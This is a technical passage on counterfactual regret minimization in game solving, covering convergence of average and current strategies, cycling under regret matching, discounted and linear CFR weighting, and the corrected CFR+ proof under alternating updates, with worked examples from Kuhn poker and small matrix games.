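Like the regret table, the second table has one entry for every action at every information set, so it doubles the memory needed for stored totals. Kuhn poker, for example, needs 24 regret totals and 24 numerators. Gibson notes that CFR never uses the average in its calculations, so a program that outputs only the current strategy can drop the second table and halve that memory. But in a two-player zero-sum game, the standard guarantee applies to the average strategy, which the program can then no longer output.

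The average doesn't affect learning, so researchers can change how they calculate it without changing the sequence of current strategies. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used this separation in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, where they had a language model rewrite parts of CFR. They put the regret totals, the rule for the current strategy and the accumulation of the average into three separate pieces of code.

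The numerators also provide a simple test for programming errors. If each information set gets one update per iteration, the numerators for calling and folding a Queen after a check must add up to the numerator for checking the Queen. In the two-iteration example, the sum and the numerator for checking are both 1. They would usually differ if the code weighted by the opponents' reach or took a plain mean.

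### The value of the average strategies

Some programs need the values of the average strategies at positions inside the tree. For example, continual resolving calculates a new strategy for the rest of the game as play proceeds, and to do this safely it needs estimates of what the opponent could earn in each part of the tree. Šustr and colleagues show that these estimates can be wrong if they are made by averaging the values CFR already calculates for the current strategies in each iteration, even with weights based on reach.

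Their example has four decisions in a row. Player 1 makes the first and third, and player 2 makes the second and fourth. At each decision, the player can go left or right. From the third decision onwards, player 1 earns 1 if both remaining moves go right and 0 otherwise. In the first iteration, both players always go right. In the second, they go right at the four decisions with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7.

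At the third decision, the value to player 1 is 1 in the first iteration and 1/5 × 1/7 = 1/35 in the second. The average strategies go right with probability 11/15 at the third decision and 11/14 at the fourth, so their value is 11/15 × 11/14 = 121/210, or about 0.576. None of the natural ways of averaging 1 and 1/35 gives this number:

| Weights for the two past values | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.514 |
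| Player 1's own reach | 0.676 |
| Full reach probability | 0.861 |
| Correct value of the average strategies | 0.576 |

Other weights based on how the players reached the third decision cannot solve the problem either. Suppose the probability of going right in the second iteration is instead 1 at the third decision and 1/35 at the fourth, with everything else unchanged. The past values are still 1 and 1/35, and play before the third decision is the same, so any such weights give the same estimate as before. But the average strategies are now worth 53/70, or about 0.757, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Šustr and colleagues print 27/35 for this value, although their formula gives 53/70, but the argument works with either number.

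The shortcut fails because both players' strategies change. If player 2's strategy were fixed, weighting the past values by player 1's own reach would give the correct answer. But when both players use averages, player 1's strategy from the first iteration can be paired with player 2's from the second, a combination that never occurred during the run.

The correct calculation includes all four pairings. At the third decision, they are worth 1, 1/7, 1/5 and 1/35. Multiplying each value by the two players' own reaches gives 1, 1/21, 1/10 and 1/210, which add up to 242/210. Dividing by the total weight, (1 + 1/2) × (1 + 1/3) = 2, gives a value of 121/210, as before.

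Šustr and colleagues also derive an exact formula that builds up this sum during the run, but it needs running totals of both players' own reach for every end position. A version that samples end positions is correct on average, but they found its estimates too variable to be practical.

The simpler estimates can still be useful. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where player 1 wins 100 for beating scissors with rock, Šustr and colleagues found that reach-weighted averages approached the correct values as the number of samples grew, while plain averages eventually moved away from them. The weighted averages also had smaller errors in the other small games the researchers tested. If the tree is small enough, a program can compute exact values by walking it once more with the average strategies after the run ends.

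## Why the current strategy can keep moving

CFR guarantees convergence only for the average strategy. The strategies being averaged may approach equilibrium, circle it or jump between distant points. All three behaviors occur among variants of regret matching, depending on the game and the order of updates.

### Average, best and last iterate

Average-iterate convergence means that the gap of the average strategies goes to zero. Best-iterate convergence means that the smallest gap of any strategy pair so far goes to zero, and last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current pair goes to zero.

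With last-iterate convergence, a program can stop at any late iteration and return its current strategy, without a second table for the average. If it has only best-iterate convergence, it must find a good iteration and save a copy of that strategy, which normally means computing best responses repeatedly during the run.

Last-iterate convergence implies the other two properties, but average-iterate and best-iterate convergence do not imply each other. In the earlier matching pennies example, the players' average strategies formed an equilibrium, but they never played a pair of strategies close to one. If they instead played the equilibrium strategies once and then always chose heads, their best iterate would be an equilibrium, but the gap of their average strategies would approach 2.

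Even if the gap of the current pair goes to zero, the strategies may not settle. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has an equilibrium strategy for every γ from 0 to 1, so a run could drift back and forth along this range forever with a gap of zero. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, point out that such drifting remains possible even if the change per iteration goes to zero. For example, the steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... shrink to zero, but their sum grows without bound. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat convergence to a single equilibrium as a separate, stronger property.

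### Why nothing pulls the strategy back

The game from the four-round run shows how the cycling arises. The row player earns 2 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. Let x and y be the probabilities that the row and column players give to their first actions. At equilibrium, both are 0.4.

The first row earns the row player 5y − 2 more than the second, and the first column earns the column player 2 − 5x more than the second. The difference between a player's two actions therefore depends only on what the opponent does. If y is 0.4, both rows earn the same, so a row player with x = 0.9 has no regret and no reason to return to 0.4.

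The column player does have a reason to move. When x is 0.9, the second column is better by 2.5, so y falls. Once y is below 0.4, the second row is better and x falls too. The table shows which way each probability moves.

| x | y | x moves | y moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | above 0.4 | up | down |
| above 0.4 | below 0.4 | down | down |
| below 0.4 | below 0.4 | down | up |
| below 0.4 | above 0.4 | up | up |

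Each row of the table leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first, so the pair of strategies circles the equilibrium. The same can happen around any equilibrium in which both players mix. At equilibrium, a player mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff, so changing the proportions doesn't affect that player's expected payoff until the opponent reacts.

Under RM, the average stays near the centre because it determines which row has the larger total regret. The row player's total for the first row minus the total for the second is the sum of 5yₜ − 2 over all T iterations, which equals 5T(ȳ − 0.4), where ȳ is the average of the column player's probabilities yₜ. As the pair circles, the row player favours each row in turn, so this difference keeps changing sign, and ȳ crosses 0.4 each time.

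### Why smaller steps do not end the motion

RM and RM+ divide the regret totals by their sum, so the same new regrets change the strategy less as the totals grow. If a player has totals of 3 and 2 and the new regrets are 0.4 and −0.6, the probability of the first action rises from 0.6 to about 0.708. With totals of 30 and 20, it rises only to about 0.610, and with 300 and 200, to about 0.601.

*Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes each RM+ update as a rotation when the player has two actions. The player's two totals are the coordinates of the tip of an arrow that starts at the origin. The new regrets are at right angles to this arrow, which is also the fact that bounds RM's regret. As long as neither total falls below zero, the update turns the arrow and makes it longer. The tangent of the angle it turns is the better action's advantage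 divided by the sum of the totals.

Each update also adds between half and all of the squared advantage to the squared length of the arrow. If the pair circles at a steady distance from equilibrium, the advantages do not shrink, so the arrow's length grows in proportion to √T and the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Steps of 1/√t add up to about 2√T over T iterations, which grows without limit. The pair therefore keeps circling, but it slows down, so running four times as many iterations only doubles the number of circuits.

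A small change between iterations is therefore not evidence that a run has converged. A program has to compute the gap to find out.

The order of updates affects whether the circles shrink. With simultaneous updates, both players respond to the old pair of strategies, so each step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. With alternating updates, the second player responds to the first player's new strategy, which removes much of this outward push. Li and Huang saw alternating RM+ spiral inward on the game above. They ran it for 200,000 iterations on each of 60 games of the same form, and in the second half of every run the row player's probability stayed within 0.04 of equilibrium. They have not proved that it stays close forever.

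### A proof for RM in rock-paper-scissors

*Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) proves that the current strategy of CFR can fail to converge in rock-paper-scissors. Each player makes only one decision in this game, so CFR is the same as RM. In the proof, the players update simultaneously and start from the same strategy, which assigns zero probability to at least one action.

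The game is symmetric, so both players always have the same regrets and play the same strategy. Let r, p and s be their current probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. A strategy earns zero against itself, so the instantaneous regrets are s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. These add up to zero, and so do the total regrets.

The three totals therefore cannot all be positive at once. After the first iteration, at least one total is always positive, so RM never falls back on the uniform strategy. Instead, it gives at least one action probability zero in every later iteration. The only equilibrium strategy plays each action one time in three, so the current strategy cannot converge to it.

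The table shows the first seven iterations when both players start with rock.

| Iteration | Rock, paper, scissors | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 |

Both players return to pure rock in iterations 12 and 13, and to pure paper in iterations 20 to 22. After 13 iterations, each player's average strategy is about (0.40, 0.21, 0.39). The pair of averages has a gap of about 0.36, compared with 2 for the current pair, rock against rock.

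RM also lacks best-iterate convergence in this run. Suppose a player never chooses scissors and plays rock with probability r. Against them, paper earns r and scissors earns 1 − 2r, and the larger is at least 1/3. The same bound holds if the missing action is rock or paper. Since both players have the same strategy, every pair of strategies has a gap of at least 2/3.

In rock-paper-scissors, whether the current strategy moves depends on where it starts. Regret matching normally starts from the uniform strategy, which is the equilibrium of this game, so both players would have no regret and stay there.

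The proof does not extend to RM+, because RM+ resets negative totals, after which the totals no longer add up to zero. If both players start with rock and use RM+, all three stored totals are positive after seven iterations (about 2.19, 0.26 and 0.44). Lee and colleagues also ran RM+ and the predictive versions of both rules with simultaneous updates, starting from a single action. None converged, but this evidence is only numerical. In their introduction, they describe CFR with either RM or RM+ as failing to converge, and Cai, Farina and colleagues later cite the theorem for RM+, although the proof covers only RM.

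### A small game on which RM+ fails numerically

The main evidence on RM+ comes from this 3 × 3 game:

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Second row | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Third row | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Regret Matching+*, Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023) introduced this matrix with a row player who receives these amounts. Cai, Farina and colleagues used the same matrix with a row player who pays them. In both versions, the only equilibrium has probabilities (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) for the rows and (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) for the columns. At this equilibrium, every row and every column gives an expected payment of 1/4.

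Cai, Farina and colleagues started four algorithms from uniform strategies and measured the gap of the current pair. With RM+, alternating RM+ and predictive RM+, the gap was still around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations. The largest possible gap in this game is 7, so these pairs were fairly close to equilibrium, but they had stopped getting closer. This suggests that the three algorithms lack best-iterate convergence as well as last-iterate convergence. With alternating predictive RM+, the gap fell to the limits of machine precision after about 1,000 iterations, although no general theorem guarantees that this algorithm converges.

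This evidence is weaker than the proof for RM because a finite run cannot rule out later convergence. Nguyen and colleagues do prove a result for a close relative of these algorithms, half-prediction RM+, which gives the prediction half its usual weight. They construct a matrix game in which its current strategy pair converges to an equilibrium under alternating updates, but under simultaneous updates from the same start, the pair's gap stays above a positive constant in the long run.

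Not every game behaves like the 3 × 3 game. When Cai, Farina and colleagues ran their algorithms on Kuhn poker written as a matrix game, the current strategies of predictive RM+ eventually did as well as those of algorithms designed to converge, and only RM+ did worse. On 25 random games with 10 actions for one player and 15 for the other, RM+, alternating RM+ and predictive RM+ all did much worse than alternating predictive RM+.

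### Sudden jumps

The smaller a player's regret totals are, the more the strategy can change in one step. If the totals are 0.01 and 0, one new regret of 0.01 for the second action changes the strategy from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

Farina and colleagues prove that, for any fixed run length, an adversary can make RM+ jump like this in every iteration. The second action is always worth 0, and the first is worth −2, 1, −2, 2, −4, 4 and so on, with the size doubling every two iterations. The stored totals are then (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (4, 4), so the player alternates between playing both actions with equal probability and playing only the second. To keep payoffs between −1 and 1, the adversary must know the length of the run and start with tiny payoffs. Farina and colleagues also prove that similar sequences exist for predictive RM+.

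These jumps do little harm to the player who makes them. Farina and colleagues show that RM+'s strategy changes by at most a constant divided by the sum of its stored totals. So a large jump can happen only when the totals are small, and then the player's regret is also small. But the opponent has to learn against a strategy that changes abruptly.

This happened with predictive RM+ on the 3 × 3 game. The row player's strategy jumped in a repeating pattern, with regret close to zero. The column player's strategy hardly moved, but its regret grew roughly in proportion to √T. Even the average strategies then converged slowly. After about 10,000 iterations, the gap for an average weighted toward later iterations was shrinking only about as fast as 1/√T. Alternating RM+ slowed to almost the same rate, whereas the slowest previously known example for RM+ converged at a rate of about T^(−0.74).

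Under plain RM+, both players' strategies moved smoothly. A pair of strategies can therefore stay away from equilibrium without any jumps, so stabilizing them does not by itself make them converge.

### Strict equilibria

Cai, Farina and colleagues also prove that if a matrix game has a strict equilibrium, RM+'s current strategies converge to it. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's.

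A strict equilibrium cannot involve mixing, because a player who mixes at equilibrium has several best responses. Each player therefore uses one action, which is better than every alternative by a clear margin as long as the opponent stays close to equilibrium. A player who deviates immediately does worse, and this pulls play back to equilibrium, unlike in the cycling game.

Suppose the row player earns 2 with the first row if the column player picks the first column and 3 if they pick the second. With the second row, the row player earns 1 and 0 respectively. The first row and first column form a strict equilibrium. If both players start with uniform strategies, RM+ moves the row player to the first row in iteration 2 and the column player to the first column in iteration 3, and neither strategy changes after that.

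Most games with hidden information require players to mix, so Cai, Farina and colleagues do not expect strict equilibria in practice. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 2 must bluff with the Jack one time in three. A unique equilibrium does not seem to be enough to make the current strategy converge, since the 3 × 3 game has one and the current strategy still keeps moving.

### Fast convergence and forgetting the past

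An algorithm can have last-iterate convergence in every game and still take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a class of optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, which count the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a prediction of the next payoffs. The theorem covers algorithms with a sufficiently small fixed step size and one of four penalties for extreme strategies: negative entropy (which gives optimistic Hedge), squared Euclidean norm, log barrier or negative Tsallis entropy.

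For any small enough δ, there is a game with two actions per player in which the gap is still above a fixed constant at some iteration later than a constant times 1/δ. So no bound on the gap that depends only on the number of actions and iterations can go to zero as the iterations increase. Optimistic Hedge is still known to converge in the last iterate, but its rate of convergence can depend on the game.

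The table gives the game for δ = 0.01, with the amounts that the row player pays.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player uses the first row with probability about 0.990, and the column player uses the first column with probability about 0.495. When both start from uniform strategies, the column player first shifts towards the second column, and the row player moves almost entirely to the first row. The first column is then better for the column player, but by at most 0.01 per iteration, so the column player takes a long time to shift back to it. Meanwhile, the first row's lead in the row player's totals keeps growing.

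When the column player's probability passes 0.495, the second row becomes better, but the row player switches only after the first row's accumulated advantage is gone, which takes a number of iterations proportional to 1/δ. The column player keeps moving during this delay and ends up far beyond equilibrium. In the simulation of optimistic Hedge, the row player's probability of choosing the first row came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, and tracking it required 1,000 digits of precision.

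The delay can affect most of a run. For the squared Euclidean penalty, Cai and colleagues proved in 2025 that no game-independent bound on the average of the gaps at individual iterations can go to zero.

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids this problem. It is a form of mirror descent and does not keep a sum of all past payoffs. The gap of its current pair of strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game and its payoffs.

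The theorem does not cover RM or RM+. RM corresponds to follow-the-regularized-leader only when that method chooses the direction in Blackwell's procedure, and RM makes no prediction. Cai, Kroer and colleagues therefore say that RM's poor performance relative to RM+ is consistent with their result but does not follow from it. RM can show the same kind of delay, as when it took 100 iterations to switch to an action that had become good. RM+ forgets negative totals, but its behaviour on the 3 × 3 game suggests that this kind of forgetting is not enough.

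The paper's title is also broader than its theorem. Cai, Kroer and colleagues leave open the general question of when a lack of forgetting makes an algorithm slow. A rule that keeps its past regrets can still converge quickly in a particular game. Li and Huang (2026) prove in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that a modified predictive RM+ whose regret vector never gets shorter converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. If the equilibrium is unique and the algorithm's final step size is small enough, its distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. That factor depends on the game, which the lower bound allows.

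## Which iterations to average, and how much each should count

A solver weights each iteration's contribution to the average strategy by the player's own reach probability, and it can also multiply that contribution by a weight wₜ that depends on the iteration number. The choice of wₜ doesn't affect learning, so one run can produce several averages with different weights.

Early strategies are usually poor. The first is uniform, and the next few are based on only a few results. With uniform weights (wₜ = 1), each of them makes up 1/T of the average after T iterations. Linear weights (wₜ = t) and quadratic weights (wₜ = t²) reduce their influence much faster. The table shows how each choice divides the total weight over a long run.

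| Weights | Share of first tenth of iterations | Share of last tenth | Final part of the run that holds half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Linear | 1% | 19% | 29% |
| Quadratic | 0.1% | 27% | 21% |

CFR uses uniform weights. The original CFR+ uses linear ones, and many later solvers use quadratic ones.

### Why RM+ allows increasing weights

The equation between gap and regret also holds for weighted averages. If the players update simultaneously and iteration t has weight wₜ, the gap of the weighted average strategies is the sum of the two players' weighted regrets divided by the total weight. The proof is the same as before, with every payoff in iteration t multiplied by wₜ. We still need to show that the weighted regrets are small, even though RM+ chooses its strategies from unweighted regrets.

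Because RM+ resets negative totals to zero, Qᵗ(a) is at least Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + rᵗ(a). Adding up these inequalities from any iteration s to the end gives

rˢ(a) + ... + rᵀ(a) ≤ Qᵀ(a) − Qˢ⁻¹(a) ≤ Qᵀ(a)

The last step holds because stored totals are never negative. The final stored total is therefore an upper bound on the regret over any stretch that ends with the last iteration, such as the last half of the run or the last ten iterations.

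A sum with non-decreasing weights is made of such stretches. With weights 1, 2 and 3, for example,

r¹ + 2r² + 3r³ = (r¹ + r² + r³) + (r² + r³) + r³

Each bracket is at most Q³, so the sum is at most 3Q³. In general, the stretch that starts at iteration s appears wₛ − wₛ₋₁ times (taking w₀ as zero). These numbers cannot be negative, and they add up to w_T. Therefore

Σₜ wₜ rᵗ(a) ≤ w_T × Qᵀ(a) ≤ w_T × Δ√(|A|T)

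Brown and Sandholm, in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, state the result for whole games. After T iterations with any positive, non-decreasing weights, the weighted average strategies form an ε-equilibrium with

ε = (w_T / Σₜ wₜ) × Δ|I|√|A|√T

where |I| counts both players' information sets. The fraction in front is 1/T for uniform weights, about 2/T for linear weights and about 3/T for quadratic weights. The last weight is never below the average weight, so no choice improves on the uniform bound. If almost all the weight is on the last iteration, the fraction is close to 1 and the bound grows with √T, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the current strategy.

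Steeper weights often help in practice. Brown and Sandholm found that CFR+ converged faster with quadratic weights than with linear ones, even though quadratic weights raise its worst-case bound by about 50%. The bound covers regrets that arrive in the least favourable order, but in self-play the later strategies are usually better.

### Why the proof fails for plain RM

RM's totals can fall far below zero, so the regret over a final stretch can be much larger than the regret over the whole run. This happens in the earlier example, where action A is always worth 0, and action B is worth −1 for 100 iterations and 1 afterwards. RM plays A almost throughout. After 200 iterations its regret is only 0.5, because B's losses in the first half cancel its gains in the second.

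Linear weights give the second half about three times the influence of the first. The weighted regret for B is 10,000.5 and the weights add up to 20,100, so the weighted average regret is about 0.498, compared with 0.0025 unweighted. In longer runs, the weighted average stays near one half if the change always comes halfway through. On the same values, RM+ has a total weighted regret of about −4,900.

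This example shows that RM has no general guarantee with linear weights, though such an average could still work in self-play, where the values come from another learner. Schmid notes that the proof justifying linear averaging for CFR+ does not extend to plain CFR.

Plain RM can still use increasing weights if it also applies them to the regrets. The player multiplies each instantaneous regret by wₜ before adding it to the total, as if the stakes in iteration t were wₜ times higher. In the earlier proof for RM, the squared length of the positive totals then grows by at most |A|Δ²wₜ² per iteration, so the weighted regret is at most

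Δ√(|A| Σₜ wₜ²)

With linear weights, dividing this by the total weight gives about 2/√3, or 1.15, times the uniform bound. Brown and Sandholm use the name "linear CFR" for CFR with linear weights on both the regrets and the average strategy.

### Discounted CFR

Weighting the regrets also shortens the delay that very bad early mistakes cause under RM and RM+. For example, Brown and Sandholm report that with three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000, CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, while Linear CFR takes 970 because later iterations soon outweigh the first.

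Adding RM+'s reset of negative totals to linear CFR made it worse than both linear CFR and CFR+ in their tests. A gentler combination worked better. Discounted CFR shrinks the stored numbers after each iteration t, using three parameters:

- It multiplies positive regret totals by tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1).
- It multiplies negative regret totals by tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1).
- It multiplies the numerators of the average strategy by (t/(t + 1))ᵞ.

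Over a whole run, the factors for the average multiply to (t/T)ᵞ, so iteration t has a weight proportional to tᵞ. Several algorithms are special cases:

| Algorithm | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+ with quadratic averaging | ∞ | −∞ | 2 |
| Recommended discounted CFR | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

With β = 0, the program halves every negative total in each iteration. If an action keeps producing a regret of −1, its total settles near −2 instead of falling without limit. In the earlier example, where B becomes good after 100 iterations, discounted CFR plays B with probability above 0.9 from iteration 103 onwards, while RM doesn't play B until iteration 201.

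Some solvers save time by temporarily skipping actions with very negative regret, but they can't do this with β = 0 because no total becomes very negative. Setting β to 0.5 lets totals fall without limit again. This setting performed about as well as β = 0 in the poker tests but noticeably worse in Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes.

When Brown and Sandholm introduced discounted CFR in 2019, CFR+ was the fastest algorithm of this kind. They compared the two on a small version of Goofspiel and on four no-limit Texas hold'em endgames from Libratus, a program that had beaten top professionals. Discounted CFR was usually ahead by a factor of two or three in poker and about equal in Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best relative to CFR+ in the two endgames that began with $500 in the pot and up to $20,000 still to bet, where a bad action could be very expensive. Linear CFR fell behind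 CFR+ in long runs.

The theorem for discounted CFR bounds ε by

6Δ|I|(√|A| + 1/√T) / √T

This bound is about six times as large as the one for uniform averaging, so the faster method has the weaker guarantee, as was also the case with linear and quadratic weights.

### Schedules that change during a run

With a fixed γ, the weights follow the same curve over the run, however long it is. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, instead start γ at a high value, such as 30, and gradually lower it.

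Their argument is about the factor by which the program multiplies the old numerators. With γ = 2, the factor reaches 0.9 at iteration 19, so from then on each step keeps at least 90% of what the average already contains. If γ stayed at 30, the factor would not reach 0.9 until iteration 285.

The program applies such a factor again in every later iteration, so the early factor alone is not a good measure of how much the first iterations matter. After 1,000 iterations with quadratic weights, the first 19 hold about seven millionths of the total weight. The more important difference is in the middle of the run. Quadratic weights leave the first half with 12.5% of the total, while a fixed γ of 30 would leave it with less than a billionth and put half the weight on the last 2.2% of iterations.

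An average this steep works only if recent strategies are good or their errors cancel within a short stretch of iterations. Lowering γ during the run lengthens that stretch. The program never multiplies the old numerators by more than 1, so the weights never decrease from one iteration to the next, as the RM+ argument requires.

Zhang and colleagues tuned their schedules on three small games and then applied them unchanged to 17 games. They used one schedule in predictive CFR+ (CFR with predictive RM+) and three in discounted CFR, one each for α, β and γ. For the same running time, the schedules often improved the solution by several orders of magnitude. Both versions have worst-case convergence guarantees if the parameters stay within certain ranges.

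The schedules are also simpler than dynamic discounted CFR, an earlier method in which a trained agent adjusts the parameters during the run. Training that agent took 24 hours on 200 processor cores, while Zhang and colleagues' schedules needed fewer than 15 extra lines of code.

### Rules found by a language model

In February 2026, Li and colleagues searched over programs to find weights and update rules together. Their system, AlphaEvolve, repeatedly uses a language model to modify a program and favours the versions with the best scores. They began with CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four training games.

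The search produced volatility-adaptive discounted CFR (VAD-CFR), which leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. After that, it weights iteration t by t raised to a power between 2 and 3.5, multiplied by two other factors. The power and the factors depend on the size of the latest regrets, so a later iteration can get less weight than an earlier one.

Li and colleagues then simplified the program by hand. The result, warm-started optimistic predictive CFR (WOP-CFR), also ignores the first 500 iterations but gives the others plain quadratic weights. Its discount exponents are 1.5 for positive totals and −0.1 for negative ones. It adds a prediction that fades over time and raises the predicted positive totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities.

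To find out which parts of VAD-CFR mattered, they removed one part at a time and measured exploitability on 14 games that the search had not used. The table converts their average scores, which leave out the most extreme games, into factors.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Increase in exploitability on unseen games |
|---|---|
| Average from the first iteration | about 100 times |
| Discount positive and negative totals equally | about 12 times |
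| Remove the prediction and the power of 1.5 | about 8 times |

The delay, which leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average, was the most important part, but its effect depends on the length of the run. With quadratic weights and no delay, those iterations would make up an eighth of the total weight in a run of 1,000 iterations. In a run of 10,000, they would make up about 0.01%, so leaving them out would make little difference. A run that stops before iteration 500 has no average to return.

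Li and colleagues say that an exponent of −0.1 makes the algorithm discard negative regret almost instantly, but WOP-CFR still keeps a third of a negative total at iteration 1,000, compared with half in the recommended version of discounted CFR. Their test compared −0.1 with 1.5, not with the older setting of 0, so it supports discounting negative totals faster but does not show that −0.1 is better than 0.

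Compared with older algorithms, including a scheduled version of predictive CFR+, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and WOP-CFR in 14. WOP-CFR did slightly better than VAD-CFR on the unseen games and worse on the training games, which suggests that some of the removed code had fitted the training games too closely. Neither algorithm has a convergence proof, and both come from a single AlphaEvolve run.

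The delay is compatible with the theory of RM+ because weights of zero followed by t² are non-decreasing. Starting the average halfway through raises the constant in the bound only from about 3 to 3.4. The proof does not cover WOP-CFR, because WOP-CFR also changes how it stores regrets and chooses strategies.

### How alternating updates break the averaging proof

The equation relating the gap to regret assumes that both players update simultaneously, but in CFR+ and discounted CFR they normally alternate. If player 1 updates first, player 1 measures regret on the pairs (σ₁ᵗ, σ₂ᵗ), and player 2 measures it on the pairs (σ₁ᵗ⁺¹, σ₂ᵗ).

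Farina and colleagues found a two-action game in which both players then have zero regret while their average strategies stay away from equilibrium. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and player 2 pays player 1 one chip only if both choose 1. Suppose both players choose 0 in odd iterations and 1 in even iterations.

Player 1 measures regret on the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and so on, and earns a chip on every second pair. Always choosing 1 would earn the same, so player 1's regret is zero. Player 2 measures regret by pairing each of its choices with player 1's next one, which gives (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. Player 2 never pays anything on these pairs and cannot do better, so its regret is also zero.

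After any even number of iterations, each player's average strategy chooses 1 half the time. Player 1 could earn half a chip against player 2's average by always choosing 1, and player 2 could pay nothing by always choosing 0. The gap is therefore 0.5, no matter how long the run is.

This exposed a mistake in the 2015 convergence proof for CFR+ by Tammelin and colleagues, who had used the equation for simultaneous updates. It did not show that CFR+ fails, because RM+ would not produce this sequence of strategies.

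### The corrected equation

Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by keeping the payoffs that no longer cancel. Adding the two players' regrets now gives

gap of (σ̄₁, σ̄₂) = [R₁(T) + R₂(T) − D(T)] / T

D(T) = Σₜ [u₁(σ₁ᵗ⁺¹, σ₂ᵗ) − u₁(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂ᵗ)]

The improvement term D(T) is player 1's total gain from switching to each new strategy while player 2's strategy stays the same. Burch and colleagues state the result as an upper bound. Li and Huang, in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, point out that it is an exact equation and also holds for weighted averages.

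In the counterexample, player 1 gains nothing by switching from 0 to 1 when player 2 chooses 0, and loses a chip by switching from 1 to 0 when player 2 chooses 1. The average improvement is −0.5 per iteration, so the gap is 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The two averages also cover different iterations. Player 2's average uses strategies 1 to T, but player 1's uses strategies 2 to T + 1, because player 2 measured regret against those strategies. If the averages are weighted, player 2's strategy t and player 1's strategy t + 1 both get weight wₜ. This offset matters less as the run gets longer, but on a version of liar's dice with 51,176 positions, Li and Huang found that it still reduced exploitability by about 15% after 10,000 iterations.

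### Why RM and RM+ do not make the updated player worse off

The repair needs D(T) to be at least zero. Burch and colleagues prove that when RM or RM+ updates a strategy, the new strategy always earns at least as much as the old one against the action values used in the update.

Let P(a) be the positive part of an action's total before the update and P′(a) the positive part afterwards. If some new total is positive, the new strategy earns the following amount more than the old one:

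Σ_a P′(a) r(a) / Σ_a P′(a)

RM's right-angle property makes Σ_a P(a) r(a) zero, so subtracting it from the numerator changes nothing:

Σ_a [P′(a) − P(a)] r(a) / Σ_a P′(a)

The positive part of an action's total regret cannot fall when its instantaneous regret is positive, or rise when it is negative, so every term in the numerator is zero or positive. If no total is positive after the update, none was positive before it, so the strategy is uniform both times and earns the same.

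In the earlier example with action values 0, 2 and 4, the strategy (0.75, 0, 0.25) earned 1. With the same values, RM's next strategy, (1/3, 0, 2/3), would earn 8/3, and RM+'s next strategy, (2/7, 1/7, 4/7), would earn 18/7.

The argument also covers discounted CFR, because multiplying all positive totals by the same number leaves the strategy unchanged, but it does not cover predictive RM+, whose strategy is not proportional to its stored totals. This is one reason convergence under alternating updates is harder to prove for predictive rules.

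In a game tree, several decisions change at once. Burch and colleagues start with each player's last decisions, where the result for a single decision applies directly. Better play there cannot lower the values of the actions that lead to those decisions. At the previous decision, the new strategy does at least as well as the old one under the old action values, and the new values are no lower. Repeating this argument up the tree shows that the player's expected payoff never falls.

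### The guarantee for CFR+

The last step is to add linear weights. Burch and colleagues treat the weighted average as a plain average over a longer run in which iteration t appears t times. The bound on RM+'s weighted regret still applies, and every improvement is still zero or positive. They conclude that for CFR+ with alternating updates and linear averaging,

gap ≤ 2Δ|I|√|A| / √T

where |I| again counts both players' information sets. In Kuhn poker, this is about 136/√T, so 46 million iterations guarantee a gap of 0.02. The corresponding bound for plain CFR with uniform averaging and simultaneous updates is half as large and needs a quarter as many iterations. The theorem restores the guarantee that Tammelin and colleagues had stated.

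### Four alternating rounds

The improvement term can account for most of the difference between regret and gap. An example is the earlier game in which the row player earns 2 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. Both players use RM+ with alternating updates, and the row player updates first. The table shows each player's probability of choosing their first action.

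| Round | Row player before update | Row player after update | Column player before update | Row player's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
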